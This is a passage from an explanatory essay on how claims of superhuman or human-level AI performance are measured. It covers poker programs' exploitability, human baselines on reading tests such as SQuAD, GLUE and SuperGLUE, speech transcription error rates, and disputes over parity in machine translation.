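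Brown and Sandholm also take the program's steady results as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. But the professionals in the first experiment played fewer than 4,000 hands each on average, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents. Go players had used KataGo for years without finding a reliable way to beat it.

### Losing more than a player who always folds

In no-limit hold'em, nobody can calculate exactly which strategy would win the most against a program. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore computed a lower limit on exploitability with a simple probing opponent. The probe can look up in the program's strategy how often it would take each action with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. After every action, the probe updates the probability of each hand, then makes the bet that would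 win the most if both sides only checked and called from then on. Because the probe follows the rules of poker, it cannot win more on average than the best strategy would.

They first tried it on some very bad strategies, including one that always calls. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in whenever one's chance of winning is above half. That happens in half of the hands, and the bet then wins three times out of four. The average profit is

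0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand,

or 5,000 per 100 hands.

The probe then played four strong programs from the annual computer poker competition. It won 402 bb/100 from Slumbot, 330 from Act1, and more than 470 from each of two versions of Hyperborean. All four would have lost far less by folding every hand. The programs lost most of this by grouping similar cards together and playing them alike. Even a probe that could only call or fold won 41 bb/100 from Act1, the least exploitable of the four.

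Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition. Slumbot had the higher win rate, but Moravčík and colleagues note that less than 2 bb/100 separated the two in direct play and that chance could explain the difference. Act1 was clearly less exploitable than Slumbot. A player who always folds was less exploitable than either, although it loses to any competent program.

These losses are a poor guide to what a human could win. The probe could look up the program's exact probabilities, whereas a person has to infer them from the hands played. Claudico also relied on a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game, and four of the best human specialists won 9 bb/100 from it, not 300. A match against humans shows what those players could find in the time they had, while the probe estimates what a fully informed opponent could win, much like the adversaries that researchers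 trained against frozen Go programs.

A program can be exploitable even if a probe fails to beat it. Lisý and Bowling tested their probe on a program that did not group cards but used only a few bet sizes. When limited to the same sizes, the probe lost 54 bb/100, although an exact calculation showed that the best possible opponent could win 9 bb/100 in that restricted game. With other bet sizes, the probe won 240 bb/100. Against DeepStack, it lost at least 38 bb/100 in every setting. DeepStack is therefore much harder to exploit than the older programs, but its actual exploitability is unknown.

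Libratus's developers measured exploitability only in small versions of poker, where it can be calculated exactly. In one version, rounding unfamiliar bets to a known size exposed the program to possible losses of 146 bb/100. Computing a new response to those bets reduced the possible losses to 12 bb/100, which is good evidence that Libratus had fixed the weakness Polk saw in Claudico.

Tests of Libratus show how a change can improve one metric while worsening another. Dropping rarely used actions improved its precomputed strategy's result against the previous champion program from a loss of 0.8 bb/100 to a win of 1.8, although chance could account for the difference. It also made the strategy more predictable and so easier to exploit. The full program did not drop these actions in the last two betting rounds.

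In limit hold'em, an early program called Polaris lost a match against professionals in 2007 and beat a different group in 2008, with three wins, two losses and one tie. In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved the heads-up version of the game. The computation took more than 900 processor-years and produced an 11-terabyte strategy. Its developers could calculate the strategy's exploitability exactly, and the figure was just under 0.1 bb/100, about a fiftieth of what a professional aims to win. No human, however well prepared, could win more than that on average, so the claim does not depend on which players are chosen for comparison.

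Like the balanced player in the coin game, Cepheus doesn't adjust to its opponents' mistakes, so a good professional might win more money from weak players. Whether Cepheus is "better than" that professional depends on whether "better" means winning more or losing less to the strongest possible opponent.

### Language models in 2026

Recent tests have moved on to language models, which learn mainly from text and have no built-in poker strategy. Claims about their ability vary widely. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) reports that models with extra training on card games came close to strong game programs. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims "expert-level" play in its subtitle. DeepStack's title uses the same phrase, and the experts in that study were self-described professionals.

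Some of these tests use far too few hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had each model play 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, won 1.5 big blinds a hand, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. With a standard deviation of 200 big blinds per 100 hands, the gap of about 227 big blinds over the whole test is only 0.8 standard errors. The small model also gave an unreadable answer in 79 of its 258 decisions, nearly a third, and the software checked or called for it. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model plays better.

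*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much better test. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium, and the scores were corrected using AIVAT. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 ± 3 bb/100. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7, a difference too small to rank the two. GPT-4 lost 136, and GPT-4o lost 65, about the same as a player who always folds. Stronger models have appeared since.

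The researchers who call GTO Wizard AI superhuman work for the company that sells it as a training tool for poker players. Their evidence for its strength is that it beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. An earlier version of Slumbot lost 402 bb/100 to the probe, so beating Slumbot is a much weaker result than beating specialists, as Libratus did.

No humans took part in the benchmark, but GPT-5.3's loss is close to the 14.7 bb/100 that four specialists lost to Libratus, and much smaller than the 39.4 lost by the self-described professionals who finished their matches against DeepStack. If Libratus, DeepStack and the benchmark's program are about equally close to an equilibrium, GPT-5.3 made mistakes about as costly as the specialists' and much less costly than the professionals'. That assumption is very uncertain, since the programs never played one another in these tests.

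Even then, the comparison would cover only one kind of mistake. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent, so it profits from bad plays but cannot take advantage of a predictable pattern. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock would break even against an equilibrium program but lose every round to an opponent who noticed. GPT-5.3 is similarly predictable. When its opponent raises before the public cards are dealt, it re-raises only with its very best hands and calls with nearly everything else. A specialist who spotted this could fold most hands to those re-raises and save a great deal of money, but the benchmark's score would not change.

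## The human reference group: reading and speech tests

Anyone who doubted a result against Garry Kasparov, Lee Sedol or the poker specialists could argue about how good those particular people were. In most language tests, researchers instead calculate a percentage from the answers of many people and call it human performance. Readers usually know very little about these people, and the same answers can produce very different percentages depending on the calculation.

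### Five ways to compute a human score

Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80 percent. If researchers measure agreement between two people instead, the figure is 68 percent, because both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. A majority vote of all five scores 94 percent, since it fails only when at least three are wrong. The best individual scores about 85 percent on a 100-question test, even though all five are equally good, because at least one of them usually scores above 80 by chance. If training raises each person's accuracy to 90 percent, the majority vote scores 99 percent.

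A system that scores 88 on this test is therefore 20 points better than humans or 11 points worse, depending on the method. Real people miss the same hard questions, so a vote helps them less than this. Any of the methods can be valid, depending on the use. A firm should compare a system with the average if it pays one worker to read each document, or with the vote if it pays five and has them vote. A human score is misleading when a leaderboard lists it as "human performance" without stating the method.

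### SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) by having online workers write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a run of words copied from the paragraph.

The test has two metrics. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one in the key, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the key has "movement of the monsoon trough", the answer "monsoon trough" scores zero on exact match and two thirds of a point on F1.

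At least three workers answered each test question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human's and used the others as the key. The human score therefore measures agreement between workers, which gave the lowest figure in the example above. The workers who supplied the extra answers earned $9 an hour, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. On the first version of the test, the human score was 77.0 percent by exact match. Most of the misses were about where a phrase should begin or end, as in the monsoon example, and not about what the paragraph meant.

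Stanford's leaderboard uses a revised version, on which the human score is 82.304 percent. In early January 2018 a Microsoft system scored 82.650 and one from the Chinese company Alibaba 82.440. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported Alibaba's statement that a machine had outdone a real person for the first time in such a contest. The article also said the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material.

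The test has 9,533 questions. Alibaba's system led the human score by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. Chance alone moves a score on a test of this size by about 0.4 points, or 37 questions, which is more than either lead. On F1, both systems scored below the humans, at 88.6 and 88.5 against 91.2. The human score combines the second answers of many different workers, so it is not any one person's result.

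The grading also favoured the systems. A system gets credit for matching any answer in the key, but a human answer is taken from the key and can match only the remaining answers. Suppose the answer to a question can reasonably be worded in two ways, and 70 percent of people choose the shorter. A system that has learned always to give the shorter wording matches at least one of three answers 97 percent of the time. A person who chooses as other people do, graded against two answers, succeeds 79 percent of the time, even if both understand the paragraph equally well.

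Two other groups measured human performance on SQuAD again. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that four English speakers matched the crowd's answers on only 65.0 percent of 1,000 questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested three of themselves, graduate students and postdocs, after each had practised on 500 questions and checked the answers. The three scored 88.7, 89.1 and 90.5 percent on about 1,000 questions. Compared with Stanford's leaderboard, these scores give five different dates for when machines passed humans.

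| Who stands for "human" | Score | First system above it |
|---|---|---|
| Trischler and colleagues' four English speakers | 65.0% exact match | October 2016 |
| Crowd workers, one answer per question | 82.3% exact match | January 2018 |
| The same crowd workers | 91.2 F1 | September 2018 |
| Miller and colleagues' three practised readers, on average | 89.4% exact match | May 2019 |
| The best of those three | 90.5% exact match | July 2021 |

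The dates are rough because the people in the first and last two rows answered questions from the public development set, while the systems' scores come from the hidden test set. The best reader's score is also uncertain by about two points either way. But this uncertainty can't explain a gap of nearly five years. Trischler's four people and Miller's three all appear to have been educated English speakers, and practice with the test's conventions probably explains much of the 24-point difference between the two groups' scores.

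"Better at reading" also left out most of what people read. In January 2018 every SQuAD question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system never had to notice that an answer was missing. SQuAD 2.0, released later that year, added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but were not. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best system in May 2018 had an F1 score of 66.3 on the new version, where the human score is 89.5. Systems passed it in March 2019. (The same report wrongly describes the human test as multiple choice.)

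Miller and colleagues kept the original procedure for collecting questions and changed only the source of the paragraphs. On new Wikipedia paragraphs, the systems did almost as well as before. On Amazon product reviews, their F1 scores fell by 17.4 points on average, while the three practised readers lost 3.0. On Reddit posts, the systems lost 14.0 points and the readers 2.9. XLNet, which had caught up with the practised readers on Wikipedia in 2019, scored 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, while the readers scored 92.1.

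### GLUE

GLUE is a set of nine English tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The best average score rose from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019) wanted to know how much room for improvement remained in *Human vs. Muppet*.

Online workers hired for the study received short instructions and 20 practice questions for each test. Anyone who got at least 65 percent of the practice questions right could continue. This threshold was deliberately low because workers could look at the answers and then change their own. For each test, five workers labelled 500 questions (145 for the smallest test), and the majority label counted as the human answer. The human average over the nine tests was 87.1.

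Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and they had evidence that it was. On the grammar test, their workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study, whose answers were also combined by vote, had scored 71.3. The systems had also had far more practice than the workers. On the Quora test, Google's model BERT trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and got 89.3 percent right, compared with the workers' 80.4. When Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 500 pairs, it got 75.4 percent, less than the workers, who had seen 20 pairs. Some of BERT's lead therefore came from learning how Quora's labels worked, which Nangia and Bowman found hard to explain in instructions.

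They also calculated scores using only the questions on which all five workers agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap widened from 6.6 points to 10.2. This filter removes questions with unclear instructions, but it also removes questions that people find hard, which favours the human score. A fair human score for GLUE probably lies somewhere between 87.1 and 93.7.

The workers' average score was 3.2 points higher than the best system's, but that lead came entirely from one small test of common sense, on which they beat the machine by 30.8 points. On the other eight tests, the system was already ahead by about a quarter of a point on average. By the summer of 2019, within months of the baseline's publication, XLNet had reached 88.4 on GLUE as a whole.

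### SuperGLUE and the audit of 2023

By then, several of the same researchers had prepared a harder set of tests, *SuperGLUE* (2019). They used a stricter procedure for the human scores they collected themselves. Workers trained first, only those at or above the median in training could continue, and five of them voted on each question. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour. Systems passed the overall human score of 89.8 at the beginning of 2021.

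Declerck and colleagues traced how each of these human scores was produced. SuperGLUE's creators collected six of the ten and took the other four from earlier papers, each with its own method. On a test of word meanings, the human score of 80.0 is a plain average over small samples. On MultiRC, a reading test, the score comes from a vote of four native speakers. On ReCoRD, a test based on news articles, the answers came from 2,257 workers who earned about $3.60 an hour. The overall human score on the leaderboard therefore mixes a vote of trained workers, a plain average of individuals and the answers of very low-paid workers.

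The workers also answered only 100 questions on each of six tests, while the systems took the full tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that was 3 percent of the test. The workers scored 89.0 and the best system 92.4, but the 95 percent interval for the workers runs from about 81 to 94, so the system's lead could be due to chance. The small samples also make the human wins less certain. On a test of cause and effect, the workers got all 100 questions right and the best system scored 99.4, but someone with a true rate of 99 percent would get a perfect score on 100 questions more than a third of the time.

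Some questions had wrong answers in the key. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key gives "yes" to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key for a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system may not, because it can pick up patterns in how the workers who wrote the questions tended to answer. Earlier studies had found systems that did well on some inference tests without seeing the sentence they were supposed to reason from.

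Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead on ReCoRD, and that pay on MultiRC, which was not reported, might explain why people got 18 percent of its questions wrong. That is plausible, but the ten tests differ in too many other ways to separate the effect of pay from that of difficulty. The evidence of unequal samples and faulty items is much stronger because anyone can check it. The systems outscored people on six of the ten tests, but Declerck and colleagues concluded that this was no real evidence of superhuman ability. They added that without new tests under fair conditions, they couldn't claim that people were still better either.

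### Two human error rates for one speech test

In speech recognition, two companies measured how accurately people transcribe the same recordings and got different results. The recordings, from a collection called Switchboard, are telephone calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic. The metric is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

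In October 2016 Microsoft researchers announced human parity on this test. They had sent the recordings through the company's ordinary commercial transcription process, in which one professional types a transcript and a second listens again and corrects it. The professionals had an error rate of 5.9 percent. Microsoft's system had a rate of 5.8 percent, according to the revised version of the report, a difference of about 20 words in a test of roughly 21,000.

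Researchers at IBM doubted Microsoft's figure for human error and measured it again. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth person checked each transcript. Their error rates after checking were 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent, and IBM reported the lowest as the human error rate in March 2017. IBM's own system had an error rate of 5.5 percent, lower than Microsoft's human figure, but IBM said that it had not yet reached human performance. Microsoft's system reached 5.1 percent that August.

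Both human figures are reasonable, because they measure different things. Microsoft measured what a customer gets from a normal transcription service, and IBM measured what a careful professional can do. Taking the best of three made IBM's figure only slightly harder to beat, since the average of the three was 5.3.

The choice of human reference group mattered far more on CallHome, a second set of recordings in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Microsoft measured a human error rate of 11.3 percent, while IBM measured 6.8 percent. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0 percent, which was level with people by Microsoft's figure but about 60 percent higher than people's by IBM's. The public argument was mostly about Switchboard, where the two human figures were less than one percentage point apart.

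### When a system is far above the baseline

A developer can reply to these objections that a flawed human baseline stops mattering once a system scores far enough above it. This is true in chess, where the best programs beat every human easily, so the choice of human opponent doesn't matter. The argument works if the system's lead is larger than the disagreement about what humans score.

SQuAD fails that test. The best system on Stanford's leaderboard, from July 2021, scored 90.6 percent, 8.3 points above the official human score. That lead is nearly 800 questions, so the system clearly beat hurried crowd workers graded by that method. But it was only 1.2 points above the average of Miller's practised readers and level with the best of them. The 8.3-point lead is also small compared with the range of measured human scores, which run from 65.0 to 90.5.

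On a test scored out of 100, a system also can't score far above a good human baseline. People wrote SuperGLUE's questions and supplied most of the answers, so a low human score usually means that the workers were careless, the instructions were unclear or the answer key was wrong. The systems' largest lead, 7.8 points, was on MultiRC, where people scored 81.8. Where people scored 100, no system could lead. A large lead over humans on such a test is therefore partly a sign of a weak human baseline.

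A lead on one kind of text also does not guarantee a lead on another. XLNet scored 7.6 points above the official human score on SQuAD by exact match, but more than 10 F1 points below practised readers on Amazon reviews.

All of these results concern older systems, most of them trained specifically for the test. ChatGPT, tested in early 2023 without such training, did worse than both the specialised systems and the human baselines. It scored 58.0 on the cause-and-effect test that people had answered perfectly. Models have improved a great deal since then, and neither that score nor XLNet's drop on product reviews shows how well current models read. Their developers now mostly report results on harder tests, and the latest entries on Stanford's leaderboard date from September 2023. Current models would very probably score near the top of SQuAD and SuperGLUE, but practised people do too, so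 these tests could not measure how far ahead of people the models are.

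## The judges: machine translation

Unlike reading tests, translation has no answer key, because a sentence can have many good translations that share few words. People therefore have to judge the quality, so a parity claim depends on who the judges are, what they see and which human translation they compare with the machine's.

### How people score translations

Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition. The organisers collect new texts, commission translations from agencies, and have people rate these together with the machine translations.

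For several years the main method was direct assessment, in which a rater saw one translation and moved a slider between 0 and 100. Because some raters were stricter than others, the organisers subtracted each rater's average from their scores and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If a rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a score of 70 becomes +0.5. A score of 50 from a stricter rater, who averages 40 with the same standard deviation, also becomes +0.5.

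The rater also needs something to check the translation against, either the source text or a human translation, called the reference. A rater who uses the source text must know both languages. A rater who uses the reference only needs to know the target language, but may mark down a good translation because it is worded differently from the reference.

In two newer methods, raters mark errors in the translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater labels each error by type and severity. A minor error typically adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Lower scores are better. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is simpler, the rater highlights errors as minor or major, then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

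### Microsoft's claim

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft based their claim of parity in Chinese-to-English news translation on direct assessment, in which bilingual crowd workers rated each translation against the Chinese. They used 2,001 sentences that WMT had collected in 2017. The best system and the professional translators both averaged about 69 out of 100. The difference was not statistically significant, which met the paper's definition of parity.

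Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could evaluate them again. Within months, two groups challenged three features of the original evaluation: the raters saw sentences one at a time, part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and the raters were not translators.

### Sentences without their documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the human translation. The translators saw either single sentences or whole articles. Some judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, and others judged which was better English. Some answers were ties.

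| Question | What the translators saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 41% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 52% | 37% | 0.03 |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 51% | 32% | 0.003 |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 50% | 22% | Below 0.001 |

On meaning, the translators leaned slightly, but not significantly, towards the machine when they saw single sentences, and preferred the human version when they saw articles. That shift is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.01, if the ratings are independent). Using professional judges would therefore not have been enough to overturn the claim about meaning. On the quality of the English, the translators preferred the human version in both conditions.

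Some translation errors show up only when a reader sees the whole text. *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (Flückiger, Amrhein et al., 2025) gives an example from instructions for a web browser. DeepL translated the German word *Startseite* as "start page" in some places and "home page" in others. Either is fine on its own, but a reader might think they were two different things.

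The same study, by researchers at Supertext, also found that the result can depend on whether sentences or texts are counted. Translators working for the company compared the two systems sentence by sentence, with the full text in view. In three of the four language directions, they mostly had no strong preference. When the researchers instead counted the texts in which each system had won more sentences, Supertext led in those three directions. These leads are weak evidence of a real difference, because the clearest was 10 texts to 7, with three tied, and two equally good systems would often differ by that much.

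Rating whole documents yields fewer ratings, one instead of 20 for an article of 20 sentences, and fewer ratings make parity easier to declare. As a compromise, WMT in 2019 showed raters the sentences in their original order and collected a rating for each. But raters could not look ahead, and Toral points out that a headline can be ambiguous until one has read the article.

### Texts that were already translations

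About half of the sentences in Microsoft's test came from English news stories that someone had translated into Chinese for WMT, and the system had to translate them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, and it often keeps traces of the first language's structure, which makes it easier to translate back.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018) compared the translations separately for each original language of the text. When they considered only text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity.

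A made-up example shows how a mixed test can hide such a gap. Suppose raters prefer the human translation for 116 of 200 sentences from articles originally written in Chinese, and for 92 of 200 from articles originally written in English. The human lead on the Chinese articles is significant, with p about 0.03. When the two sets are pooled, raters prefer the human translation for 208 of 400 sentences, p is about 0.45, and the result counts as parity. For someone who wants to read Chinese news in English, only the result on the Chinese articles matters.

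WMT dealt with this objection in 2019 by using only texts originally written in the language from which the systems translate.

### Judges who were not translators

The 2018 study by Toral and colleagues also compared professional translators with other bilingual raters. The translators distinguished human from machine translations more clearly and agreed with one another more often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.254 for the translators and 0.13 for the others. Both figures are low, so even experts often disagree about which of two translations is better.

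Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They had professional translators mark errors in translations by people and by the top systems from WMT's 2020 competition, in two language directions, with the full document in view. In Chinese to English, WMT's raters had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The professionals ranked it and a second human translation ahead of all eight systems, with 3.6 and 3.4 error points per passage against 5.0 for the best system. In English to German, WMT's raters had ranked two systems above one human translation and placed another, a deliberate paraphrase, last of ten. The professionals ranked all three human versions above every system, and the two that were not paraphrases had fewer than half the best system's error points.

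The professionals differed from WMT's raters in expertise, method and how much context they saw. To separate these effects, Freitag and colleagues had professionals and crowd workers score translations on the same simple scale. The professionals' scores matched the error counts much better than the crowd's did, so expertise probably explains a large part of the reversal.

Professional translators do not always reach a different verdict from other raters, however. Toral reassessed WMT's 2019 claim of parity for English to Russian with four translators and two other bilingual raters. Both groups preferred the human translation, the translators by 42.3 to 34.4 percent and the others by 45.5 to 35.8, and both differences were significant. Crowd workers had supplied about two thirds of the original 2019 ratings, and machine translation researchers had supplied the rest. Fewer than half of the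 crowd's ratings came from workers who had passed quality control.

### One system, three verdicts

Toral's test of the German to English system that Facebook entered in WMT's 2019 competition shows most clearly how much the judges matter. WMT had two human translations of the same texts. It used one, A, as the reference and entered the other, B, in the competition as if it were a system's output. Raters compared B and Facebook's output with A, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly, so WMT concluded that the system had reached parity.

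Toral showed three judges the first 20 documents of the test (317 sentences), with the German and all three translations side by side. Two judges were professional translators, and the third was a non-translator with native English and advanced German. The p-values exclude ties.

| Human translation | Judge | Preferred the human | Preferred the system | p-value | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
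| A | Translators | 39% and 42% | 40% and 46% | 0.4 | Parity |
| A | Non-translator | 22% | 59% | Below 0.001 | Superhuman |
| B | Translators | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | Below 0.001 | Inferior |
| B | Non-translator | 19% | 66% | Below 0.001 | Superhuman |

The system's output was the same in all four rows. The translators rated it level with one professional translation and clearly worse than the other, while the non-translator rated it much better than both.

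Both translators preferred human translation B to human translation A, by 49 to 35 percent and 56 to 37 percent, while the non-translator preferred A by 40 to 30 percent. WMT had therefore used A, which the professionals thought was worse, as its standard, and had graded B by its resemblance to A.

Translation B probably lost some points for differing from translation A. Toral compared the wording of each pair of translations using BLEU, which scores overlapping words and phrases from 0 to 100. The system and A scored 35.9, the system and B 26.5, and A and B 21.9. Raters who marked translations down for departing from A would therefore have penalised B more than the system. Whether raters do this is disputed, and Toral cites studies that found such a bias and one that did not.

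With only three judges, the low p-values show that these people had consistent preferences, not that other people would share them. The two translators judged the same sentences, so their ratings are not fully independent, but even with half as many ratings, the preference for B over the system would still be significant, at about 0.001. Having only one non-translator is a bigger problem, because one person can't represent bilingual readers in general. In English to German, three other non-translators preferred the machine by only 42.3 to 36.7 percent, a difference just short of significance.

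The translators were fallible too. One of the eight in Toral's study, which covered three language directions, thought a machine had produced every translation. The two who judged German to English had low agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.32), although it was well above their agreement with the non-translator (0.11 and 0.13).

Toral concludes that professional translators should be the judges if accuracy is the aim. But most users of machine translation are not translators, and Toral leaves open whether a system should count as equal to humans if its users can't tell the difference. The answer depends on what the translation is for. Someone reading a hotel review may only need a translation that seems good, but a bilingual reader who overlooks a wrong figure in a contract is still bound by it.

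### Parity claims after the objections

By 2024, WMT's organisers had addressed the three objections raised in 2018. They hired professional annotators, had them rate passages as part of a document, and used only texts originally written in the source language. Even so, machine translations did better than before.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the WMT campaigns in which raters marked errors by the MQM method. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, a human translation ranked second of 15 entries for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. The two human translations for English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

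The language pairs changed from year to year, which weakens the comparison. Only English to German appeared in all three campaigns. Its human translations ranked first and third in 2022, first in 2023, and sixth and ninth in 2024, which is the best evidence that machines had caught up. But the raters, guidelines and texts also differed, so Kim and colleagues compare ranks rather than scores.

Ranks also don't show how large the gaps between entries are. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported the official results, based on ESA ratings, in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. In seven of 11 language pairs, including English to German and English to Spanish, human translations were in the winning cluster, a group at the top that the ratings could not reliably separate. The best systems translated into Spanish almost without errors, and when many entries are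 close to perfect, a few minor errors can separate first place from eighth. In English to German, one system ranked above both human translations, but Flückiger and colleagues note that the difference was not significant.

In 2024, human translators came first in none of the three language pairs compared by error counts, but they tied for first in most of the 11 pairs compared by overall scores.

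Kocmi and colleagues also took the human translations' good results as a sign that their rating method worked well. This is reasonable when everybody knows that humans translate better, but circular when that is the question. Organisers who judge methods this way will be inclined to distrust a method under which machines win.

The quality of the human translations varied too. Different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies. Before the competition, the organisers checked the agencies' work with a program based on GPT-4 and found that Russian and Hindi scored worst. The Russian agency improved its translations. The Hindi agency insisted that its work was flawless, but months later the human raters put its translations in the third cluster. Beating them is a much weaker result than beating good Hindi translators. Kim and colleagues found that raters had marked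 at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human passages, depending on the language pair. These rates also reflect how strict the raters were, since the 2022 English-to-Chinese translation had errors marked in 86 percent of its passages and still ranked first.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers deliberately made the 2025 test harder. They used a program to predict, from the source text alone, how badly systems would translate it. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents predicted to be hardest and removed garbled ones by hand. They also replaced ordinary English news reports with opinion pieces, which tend to be more literary.

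Harder texts did not restore the human lead. Human translations were in the winning cluster in six of 15 language pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it in 14. Only eight of the 11 pairs from 2024 were tested again, and the new ones included Maasai and Bhojpuri, for which good translators may be harder to find, so the fall from seven of 11 to six of 15 is not clear evidence of a trend.

In the 2026 results, human translators appear to have regained the lead. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the results from the published ratings, which cover more than 100,000 items. WMT had planned a contrastive evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. Human translation from scratch had the highest average of all 44 entries in the 16 language pairs they studied. Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth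 or second, depending on how they calculated the average.

The results differ because the documents vary in length. A software document could contribute dozens of rated passages, while a spoken one, such as a video transcript, counted as a single passage. News and social media therefore have the most influence when every passage counts equally, but speech, which was hard for machines, has the most when every document does. Kanojia and colleagues found that their own entry, a selection from the output of seven models, dropped from 13th to 20th when documents counted equally.

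The human lead is less certain than it looks because only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations. An overall average therefore compares people and systems on different sets of texts, and scores are not comparable between language pairs.

The entry from Kanojia and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the human translators and the strongest systems, because raters scored it on the same passages as each group. Human translators working from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than this entry on the 100-point scale. Six of the strongest systems scored about 4 to 7 points higher, based on averaging the gaps that Kanojia and colleagues report for different parts of the test. This suggests that the best systems and the human translators were about level. It is only an estimate, because the two comparisons cover different passages, but it is more informative than the raw ranking.

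### AI systems as judges

Many developers now use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a model from the company Cohere, relies on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the model's translations of the 2026 test.

These judges can rank translations in the opposite order to human raters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave machine translations post-edited by humans an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human raters put translation from scratch first. Before seeing the human ratings, the developers suggested that the judge might favour polished text, or translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited ones do. The human ratings make the second explanation more likely, though the two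 sets of averages do not cover exactly the same texts.

### Texts that leading models fail

WMT's texts, even the difficult ones, are samples of what people write and say. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, September 2026) consists of examples that people chose because leading models get them wrong. The first version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

A contributor writes or finds a text, supplies a correct translation, and then sees translations by up to ten models. The contributor also writes rules describing the errors to look for. One example is the Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?", which asks for the English word for *formaggio* (cheese). Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. The rule for this example is that *formaggio* must stay in Italian.

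An AI model, the verifier, checks each translation against the rules. The platform accepts an example only if eight of the ten models break a rule and the contributor's own translation breaks none. A second contributor who knows both languages then checks that the errors are serious and that an expert translator could have translated the text correctly.

The main results cover 911 text-only examples that Zouhar and colleagues chose partly for their difficulty. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 37 to 44 percent of them, depending on which AI model did the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28 to 36 percent, and Google Translate 1 to 4 percent. The human translations passed 90 to 99.9 percent. Stronger models have appeared since.

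The human score was bound to be high and the models' scores low because of how the examples were selected. The platform rejects an example if the human translation fails, and eight of ten models must fail every example, so the ten can't average more than about 20 percent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, they averaged 11 percent. These scores therefore don't measure how often people or models make mistakes in general. The results for the 19 models that contributors never saw are more informative. The best of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 15 to 23 percent, so the examples are hard for models in general and don't just reflect chance errors by the ten.

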